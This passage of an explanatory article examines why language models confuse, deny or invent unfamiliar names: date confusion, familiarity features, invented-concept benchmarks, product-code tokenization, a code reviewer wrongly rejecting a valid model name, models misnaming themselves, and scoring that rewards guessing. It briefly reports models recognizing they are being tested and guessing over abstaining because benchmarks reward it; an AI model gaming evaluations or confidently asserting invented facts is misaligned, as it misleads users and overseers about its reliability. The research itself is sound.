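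These results give little support to either forum explanation. The researchers also swapped the answers to 2,327 prompts where one of the models mentioned that it might be in a simulation, and to 210 where one refused. Neither swap affected date confusion more than expected from the amount of Gemini text involved. The first result counts against the idea that talk of tests and simulations teaches the behavior. The second is weaker evidence about the manipulation explanation, because most refusals have nothing to do with forged documents.

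A companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Both kinds scored similarly on a range of measures, including how often they recognized that they were being tested. So reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers, probably did not create that tendency in these versions. It could still be the original source, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the sample answers in the date experiment, had been through the full training process. The experiments explain how date confusion passes from one Gemini model to the next, but not how the first one acquired it.

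Other companies' models may have this problem too. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The Gemma models' answers expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than Qwen's did.

### Familiarity signals inside the model

In all these cases, the model has to register in some form that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that signal in three small open models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested each model on facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

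The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature $j$, they compared how often it was active on unknown and on known names:

$$s_j=f_j^{\text{unknown}}-f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the feature was active on every unknown name and no known one. The researchers wanted a general signal rather than one for, say, obscure films, so they compared features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature with the highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way. The best features were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature was active on the correct versions of both names.

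To test whether the features affect answers, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the activations $x$ while the model processed a question:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as questions about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction had a weaker effect, but could make the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist. The results were less clear in the larger Gemma 2, and in Llama 3.1 the "known" direction did not reduce refusals. The interventions were also heavy-handed, with added values about twice as large as the activations.

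A single signal can lead to quite different replies, depending on its strength. Asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified Gemma 2 guessed Berlin. As the researchers turned up the "unknown" direction, the model first replied that it had no access to such information. At a higher setting it asked for the correct spelling of the name, and at a still higher one it answered about a soccer player called "Leo Barnhart".

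The most relevant result for new products is a small check in the paper's appendix. Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on 283 real songs released after August 2024, later than the models' training data. The "unknown" feature was active on 53 percent of the titles in the smaller Gemma 2, 55 percent in the larger one and 76 percent in Llama 3.1. Some of the remaining titles probably looked familiar because songs reuse common phrases, and the larger Gemma's "known" feature was active on 22 percent of them.

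The signal could hardly have distinguished new songs from invented ones. The researchers had identified it using names from Wikidata, so the "unknown" group consisted of real players, films, cities and songs about which the model could recall no facts. The signal tracks whether the model can recall facts about a name. The claim that something does not exist must come later, when the model writes its answer.

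According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a circuit makes the model decline to answer by default, unless features for a known name suppress that circuit. When those features are active by mistake, the model answers anyway and makes up the facts. A chatbot could plausibly invent an "iPhone 18 Pro mini" this way, since every part of the name is familiar even though the whole is not. The studies described here did not test product names, so this remains a guess.

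Itai and colleagues' own study, from November 2026, asks whether a model that lacks knowledge declines in the same way as one that faces an ambiguous question or a harmful request. For each of the three causes, they built pairs of questions from one template. In the pairs for missing knowledge, for example, the question "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" has a twin about a nonexistent novel called *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged the model's activations over 64 questions of each kind and took the difference, scaled to length 1:

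$$\hat r=\frac{\bar x^{+}-\bar x^{-}}{\lVert \bar x^{+}-\bar x^{-}\rVert}$$

Here $\bar x^{+}$ is the average for questions on which the model should abstain, and $\bar x^{-}$ is the average for their answerable counterparts. Adding $\hat r$ in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made it abstain more often, and subtracting it, less often. In some layers, adding $\hat r$ also made the model decline questions it could have answered.

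The directions for the three causes are distinct but overlap a little. Between missing knowledge and harmful requests, the cosine similarity was 0.19 at the layers where steering worked best, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Even this small overlap affected the model's answers. When asked who played "Susie Trenton", an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it recalled no such character. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who does not exist. Making a chatbot less prone to refuse could therefore also make it invent more. The evidence comes from two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and leading models may be organized differently.

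This study also doesn't test whether models can tell unknown names from nonexistent ones. Its fictional names are unfamiliar and its real names come from common search questions, so the two groups differ in both familiarity and existence. Separating these factors would require a set of real but obscure names. For products launched after the training cutoff, no experiment could find a reliable signal of existence, because nothing in the model's training data establishes whether they exist.

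### Accepting things that do not exist

A chatbot that never denied anything would avoid Gemini 3's error but would accept things that don't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how often language models accept invented concepts as real. They created 62,411 concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" (from nuclear chemistry) and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining pieces of real ones. To check that the concepts were new, they searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded any that appeared there.

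The researchers asked about each concept in several ways and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each reply was an abstention. Their hallucination rate is the share of questions that did not get an abstention. They tested 21 models, but only six, all open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on the full set. These six accepted the concept 16.2 percent of the time when asked directly whether it existed, and 33.4 percent of the time when asked what it meant.

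The difference probably arises because a question like "What does X mean?" assumes that X exists, and a model that continues text plausibly will tend to accept that assumption. Most product questions make the same assumption, since people ask what a phone costs rather than whether it exists. On a smaller set of about 1,000 scientific, medical and legal terms, some models showed a very wide gap.

| Model | Accepted when asked whether the term exists | Accepted when asked what it means |
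|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |

Asking first whether a product exists therefore looks like good advice for users, but it may work less well for products than the table suggests. A product name identifies one particular thing, as the name of a festival or an election does, and the benchmark has a separate set of such names. In that set, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29.3 percent of the invented names when asked directly whether they existed, and 28.6 percent when asked what they referred to. A small festival or a variant of a network switch could easily exist without the model having read about it.

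Larger models were not consistently better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 accepted 50.9 percent of the invented terms when asked what they meant, nearly twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter version. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't measure how the leading models of late 2026 perform.

Jung and Gonen read 64 model replies that counted as abstentions and found that 17.2 percent still contained false information about something related. A chatbot might likewise correctly say that there is no iPhone 18 Pro mini but give the wrong price for the iPhone 18 Pro.

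### One threshold for two errors

The models that did best on PhantomBench may have done so partly by declining more questions in general. Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts, both common and rare. The three models that declined the most questions about invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more questions about common real ones.

A threshold explains this pattern well. Suppose the model assigns each name a familiarity score $s$ and treats the thing as real only if the score reaches a threshold $t$. It then makes errors at two rates:

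$$\text{inventions accepted}=P(s\ge t\mid\text{invented}),\qquad \text{real things rejected}=P(s<t\mid\text{real})$$

Raising $t$ lowers the first rate and raises the second. If the scores of real and invented names overlap, no choice of $t$ brings both to zero. Post-training can move the threshold without adding any knowledge, and it matters here whether developers' tests reward guessing.

Suppose that, in the Bayes example, a developer makes the later model more lenient, so that it fails to recognize 70 percent of invented products instead of 90 percent, and 6 percent of real ones instead of 10. Out of 10,000 questions, false denials fall from 980 to 588, while the number of invented products it accepts rises from 20 to 60. But the model still has no facts about the 392 real products it has stopped denying, so if it answers questions about them, it has to guess. Many of the false denials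 will then turn into wrong values, which are harder for users to notice.

Models respond most similarly to invented and real concepts when the real ones are rare, which is where technical users most need help. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with those for rare real concepts, which appeared no more than 15 times in the reference text, but only 0.32 with those for common concepts, which appeared at least 500 times. Rare concepts are a fair stand-in for an industrial sensor with one datasheet online, and a phone launched after the training cutoff is rarer still.

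PhantomBench's main score measures only one side of this trade-off. The judge only labels each response as abstaining or not, so "I don't know that term" and "that term does not exist" both count as successes. A model that denied the existence of everything would get a perfect score, so the comparison with real concepts is needed.

The benchmark also contains no product names. Its closest equivalents are a few hundred invented medical terms, some of which, like "Clutterine", could pass for drug names. Products are harder to test because manufacturers number them in sequence, so an invented name can later become real, as "iPhone 18 Pro" did. A similar benchmark for products would have to attach a date to every name and recheck the list after each launch.

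## Similar product names, version numbers and model identifiers

AMD's Ryzen 9 7950X3D has twice as much L3 cache as its Ryzen 9 7950X, so a chatbot that gives the 7950X's figure for the 7950X3D is wrong even though the figure belongs to a real product. Bing Chat made a similar error in 2023, when it described two invented processors with figures from two real ones. Names that differ by only a character or two make such errors more likely, partly because of how language models process them.

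### How an identifier looks to a language model

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the two neighbors that occur together most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay in pieces. Many tokenizers also cut long numbers into groups of up to three digits, which gives splits like these:

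| String | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 7950X | 795, 0, X |
| 7950X3D | 795, 0, X, 3, D |
| 9950X3D | 995, 0, X, 3, D |
| 20250514 (a date) | 202, 505, 14 |

The names 7950X and 7950X3D share their first three tokens, so when a model writes either one, the fourth token determines which chip it names. A model identifier can include the date May 14, 2025 without having a token for the year or the month. Models can learn to handle these fragments, but they get less training on rare strings than on common words.

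Identifiers also have no synonyms. A model can write "quick" instead of "fast" without changing the meaning, but it has to get every token of an identifier right. If an identifier has ten tokens, and the model has a 97 percent chance of getting each one right when the earlier ones are right, it will get the whole identifier right only about 74 percent of the time.

Training does little to stop a model from confusing similar products. A review of the 7950X3D mentions the same socket, coolers and games as a review of the 7950X. A model that treats the two chips as interchangeable will predict most words of both reviews well, and its loss will be higher only at the few tokens where the chips differ.

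### Codes that a model can only remember

A version number gives some indication of its place in a series, but many codes don't. The film database IMDb lists *American Ultra* as tt3316948, a number that can't be worked out from anything about the film. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) measured how much models depend on having memorized such facts by giving eight models tables containing errors and asking for corrections.

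In the film table, 190 rows had the name of a Rotten Tomatoes page, such as american_ultra, where the IMDb identifier belonged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied the right identifier for 78 of them, fewer than half, even though many of the films are well known. When the researchers replaced the films with invented ones and assigned them random identifiers, it got none right, but no model could have done better on those.

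The hospital table tests names. Its typical error is a letter replaced by an x, as if Birmingham had become "Birminghxm". The researchers made two altered copies of the table, one with invented names built from English words and one with names built from meaningless syllables, and kept the errors in the same positions. They also made a fresh table from newer records of almost the same hospitals. They scored repairs with F1, which combines precision $p$ (the share of a model's edits that are right) with recall $r$ (the share of errors it repairs):

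$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

For the columns that name or locate a hospital, the commercial models scored as follows.

| Model | Original names | Fresh records | Invented names from words | Invented names from syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

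DeepSeek still found most of the errors in the syllable names (its F1 for detection was 0.73), but it usually couldn't restore the missing letter. GPT-6.1-Sol did much better. Yang and colleagues connect this to regularities in the names, which they built from only 24 syllables, so a careful reader could narrow down the missing letter.

Product codes also follow patterns, since a manufacturer uses a small set of suffixes. But a part number with a missing character may fit several real parts, unlike a damaged hospital name, which has one correct repair. A model that repairs the part number by pattern will produce a valid code, possibly for the wrong part. The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to products, because repairing a table differs from answering a buyer's question and the commercial models ran with reasoning turned off or set low.

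### Near misses among genes and famous people

One digit can completely change the meaning of a gene or protein name, as it can with a part number. *REPAIR* (Oh and Kim, 2026) gives an example from data that a language model generated to train a scientific search system. The source document described BCL2, a protein that helps cells survive, but the generated question was about "prosurvival BCL1", and BCL1 is the name of a different gene. Oh and Kim did not measure how often such swaps happen.

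In a collection of 36.2 million tokens, 62.4 percent of the scientific concepts appeared exactly once, compared with 37 to 40 percent of the words in two general collections. Electronic parts probably have a similar distribution, with a few famous products and many that appear on only one datasheet, though nobody in these studies counted them.

Oh and Kim also found a way to reduce the confusion in search. For each query $q$, they compared the system's score for the right document, $d^{+}$, with its score for the best wrong one:

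$$\Delta(q)=s(q,d^{+})-\max_{d\ne d^{+}}s(q,d)$$

A small or negative margin means the system can hardly tell the right document from the closest wrong one. The researchers took the 40 percent of queries with the smallest margins, identified the concepts behind the confusion and fetched documents about them from scientific databases. They then trained the system on the right document alongside the most confusing wrong one. Two rounds improved a standard ranking score by 10 to 11 percent. The same method could work on a parts catalog, where the most confusing wrong document is usually the datasheet of the next model in the series.

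*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested three recent models on people's names. It showed them the names of 995 public figures and control names, including made-up ones. For each name, it asked whether they knew a real person with exactly that name and told them not to guess. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still claimed to recognize 5.1 percent of the made-up names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9 percent. Some of these answers may be honest, because a made-up name can belong to a real person and the study had excluded only fairly well-known people. A made-up part number is less likely to match a real part, but the manufacturer's naming pattern can make it look just as familiar.

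Other control names differed from a famous name by one edit. The models had instructions to report any close resemblance, and they linked between 66 and 95 percent of these names to the right celebrity. These links aren't errors, and they suggest that the models detect near misses quite well. When GPT-5.6 Luna later received a short text about a person with such a name, it filled in the celebrity's occupation only about 1 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when the text used the celebrity's exact name. The other two models never filled it in.

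*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on software package names and found them about seven times more likely to make something up about a fictional package with no typo in its name than to accept a misspelled name as real. Models are fairly good at recognizing misspellings of well-known names, but this helps little with the 7950X and the 7950X3D, because neither looks like a misspelling.

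### How manufacturers add to the confusion

Naming schemes change more often than a buyer might expect, and one name can cover quite different hardware. The specifications below come from AMD and Nvidia.

| Naming habit | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix marks a different chip | Ryzen 9 7950X: 64 MB of L3 cache | Ryzen 9 7950X3D: 128 MB |
| Desktop and laptop parts share a name | GeForce RTX 5090: 21,760 CUDA cores, 32 GB of memory | GeForce RTX 5090 Laptop GPU: 10,496 CUDA cores, 24 GB |
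| The numbering changes its pattern | Radeon RX 7900 XTX: 24 GB of memory | Radeon RX 9070 XT, from the next generation: 16 GB |

The laptop case is the hardest for a chatbot because users often leave out the part of the product name that distinguishes it from the desktop card. Someone who asks how much memory "the 5090 in my laptop" has will get the wrong number if the model relies on "5090" alone, since people write far more about the desktop card.

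The Radeon names show why extending a series is risky. In the older card's name, the second digit marks the position in the range, so a 7900 ranks above a 7800, but in the newer card's name the third digit marks it. Intel restarted its numbering when it followed the Core i9-14900K with the Core Ultra 9 285K. Two of the names that Avram Piltch invented in 2023, the Radeon 9900 XT and the Core i9-15900K, extended patterns that AMD and Intel then dropped. AMD later used a third, the 9950X3D, for a real chip with the same L3 cache and top speed as the 7950X3D, so those figures, copied from the older chip, would now be right by chance.

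### Tests on real products

In the most direct tests, a model reads two product records and judges whether they describe the same product. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) reports one such test on 2,194 pairs of records, mostly for electronics, from the shops Abt and Buy. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reached an F1 of 0.948, while a simple rule that counted shared words reached 0.950. The rule was right and GPT-4o-mini wrong on 67 pairs. In most of these, the two records shared an exact model code but had different descriptions, and GPT-4o-mini gave too little weight to the code.

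Telling the model to prioritize codes lowered its F1 on the full set to 0.914, because it missed more true matches. On a sample of the 67 failures and 50 other pairs, the same instruction had corrected 28 failures and introduced only one new error. The sample made the instruction look better than it was because it consisted largely of the cases the instruction was meant to fix.

The test is also easier than it looks because Shrestha created the non-matching examples by pairing products at random. A camera might be paired with a dishwasher, and few pairs would be as similar as the 7950X and 7950X3D. Using another set of product pairs, *BEACON* (2026) raised the share of hard, ambiguous ones from 20 to 50 and then 80 percent. Performance fell as the share rose, although methods based on large language models seemed to hold up somewhat better than older ones.

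*PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on pairs of online shop listings with photographs and text. Two listings match at the base level if they describe the same design, and at the variant level if they also agree on details such as color or size. In one task, the models had to pick the rule, if any, that made two listings different variants. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 68 percent of the time, and the worst was right 35 percent of the time.

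The researchers also asked the models directly whether pairs matched. Each gap below is the percentage of matching pairs a model identified correctly minus the percentage of non-matching pairs it identified correctly, so a positive gap means the model leans toward treating different products as the same.

| Model | Right variant rule chosen | Gap at base level | Gap at variant level |
|---|---|---|---|
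| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0% | +20.0 | −37.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | +2.4 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 57.6% | +26.1 | −22.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.4% | −2.4 | −42.1 |

Most models tended to treat different designs as the same product, and identical variants as different products. The first tendency is probably more relevant to technical products, since two processors with different caches are different designs rather than color options.

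These four models scored between 85 and 95 percent on questions about the terms, model names and attributes in product titles, but they had more trouble deciding which differences mattered. Removing the titles raised average accuracy on base-level rule questions by 8.2 points, apparently because the models had mistaken differences in sellers' wording for differences between products. However, it lowered accuracy on pairs of different products.

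You and colleagues built the test from pairs that two automatic matching systems had both got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models confuse ordinary listings. They also ran most of the models without extended reasoning. Turning it on raised the overall scores of the six models they compared by 5 to 14 points.

People make these errors too. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (2026) describes two listings for a six-quart Dutch oven with nearly identical names. Two human reviewers judged them to be the same product. Neither listing mentioned the material, but an AI agent searched the web for the barcode and found that one pot was stainless steel and the other was enameled cast iron. A barcode has no meaning to reason from, but it is a good search term because it belongs to only one product.

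*Enginuity* (2026) lists a failure, in tests on engineering diagrams, in which a model retrieves a correct part number but assigns it to the wrong item in the parts list. Checking whether the number exists would not catch this error.

### The model name that Cursor's reviewer rejected

The names of AI models are as confusing as those of processors, even for researchers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes an attempt to match the names on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, with those on the ranking site LM Arena. Only 213 of 408 could be matched. Some of the rest had no counterpart, and the two sites also wrote prefixes, dates and versions differently. The researchers avoided loose matching because a wrong match would have credited one model with another's usage.

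Software has to use these names exactly. In June 2025, a programmer working in Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, switched a program from "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest" to "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", the identifier for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released the month before. BugBot, Cursor's automated code reviewer, reported the change as a bug. According to the programmer's forum post, *FALSE BUG*, the report stated that the new name was invalid and "does not follow Anthropic's naming conventions", that Claude 4 did not exist, and that calls to the model would fail.

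| Position | Older name | Newer name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | claude | claude |
| 2 | 3-5 (version) | sonnet (size of model) |
| 3 | sonnet (size of model) | 4 (version) |
| 4 | latest (the newest release of that version) | 20250514 (date of the snapshot, a fixed copy of the model) |

The programmer guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and did not receive the current date. That would explain the claim about Claude 4, since a model with an earlier knowledge cutoff would have had no training data about it. The word order in the new name probably also contributed to the complaint about naming conventions. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all put the version before the size, so training on those names would favor "claude-4-sonnet" over a name with the size first.

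The two causes work together. If the name had kept the old order, it would have followed the existing pattern, and BugBot might not have flagged it. If the model had had a later cutoff, its training data would have included other people's code with the new order. A simple test would be to give the same reviewer both "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" and "claude-4-sonnet-20250514" and see whether it flags the second. Cursor's own software listed the model as "claude-4-sonnet", so a single product used both orders for the same model.

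BugBot had some reason to flag the order of the name. If the programmer had written "claude-sonnet-3-5-latest", the order would have been a real mistake, and a good reviewer should catch it. But a rule learned from past names can only show that a new name is unusual, not that it is wrong. BugBot could have reported that it did not recognize the name and suggested checking Anthropic's list of models. The problem is worse in the weeks after a model's release, when programmers are switching to it and a reviewer without a current list of names is least likely to recognize it.

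### Why models get their own names wrong

Chatbots can make the same kind of error about their own names. Training data ends before a model's release, so it contains a lot about the model's predecessors but little or nothing about the model itself. Unless the developer trains the model to give its correct name or puts the name in the system prompt, the most likely answer is often an older name.

One Cursor user instructed the software to begin every answer with the model's name. Cursor's log showed that claude-4-sonnet-thinking was selected for every request. By the user's count in *Claude replies it is 3.5 / 3.7 / 4*, the model called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent and Claude 4.0 Sonnet 10 percent. A single model could easily produce this mixture, because the software samples each token from a set of probabilities. The instruction also demanded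 a version number without letting the model express uncertainty, and it suggested the form "claude-x-sonnet", which puts the parts of the name in the same order as the older names.

The errors can be very specific. In January 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, selected Claude Opus 4.5 and asked which model was answering. According to *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), the model replied "Claude Sonnet 4 (claude-sonnet-4-20250514)". The user argued that such an exact identifier must come from the system's internal data. It's more likely that the model had learned the name, which BugBot had earlier rejected as invalid, from text written since the release of Sonnet 4, when programmers were putting it in their code.

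Models are better at naming their family than their version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a test of four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, queried directly rather than through the usual chatbot interface. None gave its exact name, but they gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials. This fits the idea that the family name appears throughout a model's training, while the version number is new. Models can get even their family wrong when prompts are designed to confuse them about their identity. *STEMMA* (2026) used such prompts and found that models that named the wrong developer mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

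### Whether another model was answering

Some users suspected that they were paying for one model and getting another. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, a Cursor user reported that in about two of every ten sessions, the model seemed less capable and named only older Claude models in its reasoning. The system prompt identified it as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it did not recognize that as an official Anthropic model.

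A Cursor staff member replied that the company never swaps the model a user has chosen. The staff member added that models have no information about their own identity without a system prompt, and that users had seen the same mistakes when they queried Anthropic's models directly. Google's representative gave a similar explanation for Antigravity. The Cursor user accepted that models misname themselves, but objected that they can correctly state their training cutoff, and that this one had given a date in 2024.

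The objection is weaker than it sounds. Pęzik and colleagues found that models tend to give cutoffs that are too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also be expected not to recognize the name "Claude Sonnet 4.5", because its training data came from before its release. However, the vendors' replies do not prove that no substitution took place, because the users had no way to check them.

An outsider can check by comparing a model's habits instead of its stated name. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and counted how often each gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, Parikh scores its answers against every profile and picks the highest total:

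$$S_m=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{r_i+0.1}{R_i+0.1\,D_i}$$

Here $S_m$ is the total for model $m$ over the unknown model's $k$ answers. For the $i$-th answer, $r_i$ is the number of times model $m$ gave the same answer to that question, $R_i$ is the number of its answers on record, and $D_i$ is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Unusual answers count most. Suppose one model gave "petrichor" in all eight of its recorded answers, another gave it in none of its eight, and $D_i$ is 20. The fractions are 0.81 and 0.01, so a single "petrichor" makes the first model 81 times as likely as the second. With forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time.

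Parikh then tested 96 connections to 13 open models, offered by various companies through OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was actually Gemma 4, and the model's own answer about its name was correct. Another may have been the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained. Substitution was rare in this sample, but that doesn't settle the complaints about Cursor and Antigravity, because Parikh tested neither. Both would also be harder to test, since even a short system prompt lowered the method's accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

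A user's impression that the answers resemble an older model's is even weaker evidence. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that identifies models from the sequences of whole numbers they produce. It matched 701 of 756 test answers to the correct model out of 51. Most of its errors confused closely related models. It attributed 57 percent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that share rose to 78 percent when it used five answers instead of one.

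## Why models guess a specification instead of admitting ignorance

A chatbot that confuses two part numbers, or whose training data covered neither part, could say that it doesn't know, but it often guesses instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

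One explanation is that guessed specifications result from both stages of training. Pre-training leaves gaps in what a model can recall, and the tests developers use to judge the finished model reward it for filling those gaps with guesses.

### Why pre-training produces wrong values

To write a correct specification, a model has to separate the right value from the plausible wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of writing statements with the task of judging them. In the judging task, half the statements come from the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are random plausible errors. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of plausible errors. The two error rates then obey

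$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid statements. If plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and $\delta$ is close to zero, a model that misjudges 10 percent of statements must get at least about 20 percent of its own statements wrong.

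The term $\delta$ measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that the judge would accept and the share of the training data it would accept. Pre-training keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could lower its average penalty just by scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated and a poor predictor of text.

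### What facts that appear once can reveal

The result most relevant to specifications concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Birthdays are the standard example. Suppose the training data consists of $N$ examples, each a question with an answer. A singleton is a question that the data answers exactly once, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by $N$. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent, any training method produces a model for which

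$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-r(N)-\delta$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has, and $r(N)=(6\ln N+35)/\sqrt N$ is a correction that shrinks as the training data grows.

If a large share of the facts in the data are singletons, meaning they appear only once, many similar facts are probably missing altogether. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the probability that the next item from a source will be new, and his estimate is the share of items seen once. Singletons therefore help to estimate how many prices the model never read, and the lower bound comes from those unread prices. The model may well remember a price it read on only one page.

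For specification sheets, imagine a training set with 100 million statements of specifications, of which 20 million give a value that appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.2. If every question has 500 plausible wrong answers, the bound is

$$0.2-\frac{2}{500}-\frac{35+6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}}-\delta\ \approx\ 0.18-\delta$$

A well-calibrated base model would get at least about 18 percent of such specifications wrong. Better engineering could not lower that rate much without making the model less well calibrated. The rate does not have to be much higher either, because the same research describes a training method that comes close to this minimum.

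### How well the bound fits a specification sheet

The theorem requires each right answer to be a random draw from the possible answers, independent of the others. A serial number or a firmware build number comes close, but a cache size does not. Processors in one series often have the same cache, and only a few sizes are plausible. If a question has seven plausible wrong answers, the second term is 2/7, or about 0.29. That is more than the singleton rate of 0.2, so the formula no longer gives any lower limit.

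A model can do better on cache sizes than on build numbers because it can infer a likely cache size from similar products. The same inference gives wrong answers for exceptions such as the 7950X3D.

The bound is also useful only with a lot of data. With 10,000 statements instead of 100 million, the third term alone is about 0.9. It further assumes that users ask about the same mix of products as the training data covers. Buyers ask disproportionately about new products, so their questions probably fall into gaps in the data more often than the singleton rate implies. Kalai and colleagues treat this mismatch as a separate source of error, along with mistakes in the training data, such as a typing error on a shop's website, which a model may repeat.

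The theory is also limited in what it counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, published by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, a "fact" is any statement the source of the training documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct price for a new phone. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it still assumes that the training data contains only valid ones.

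More reasoning helps with some other kinds of errors. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably in part because it reads tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But a model can't use reasoning to work out a build number it never read.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

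The theorem covers only base models. Developers can make a model that never hallucinates, for instance by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could make a chatbot admit ignorance more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess after post-training because of how developers and leaderboards score models.

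Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so even a very poor guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models take a test with 1,000 questions. Each can answer 600 questions correctly and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The model that abstains on the rest scores 600. The one that guesses scores about 640 and ranks higher, although it gives about 360 wrong answers.

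The researchers checked ten popular tests and found that nine worked this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and under the test's instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. Several of the others also use a language model as the grader, and that grader may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer as correct.

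Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention none. Answering then has a positive expected score when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$. The term $pt$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$p>t$$

For $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The paper prints 2, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

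| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
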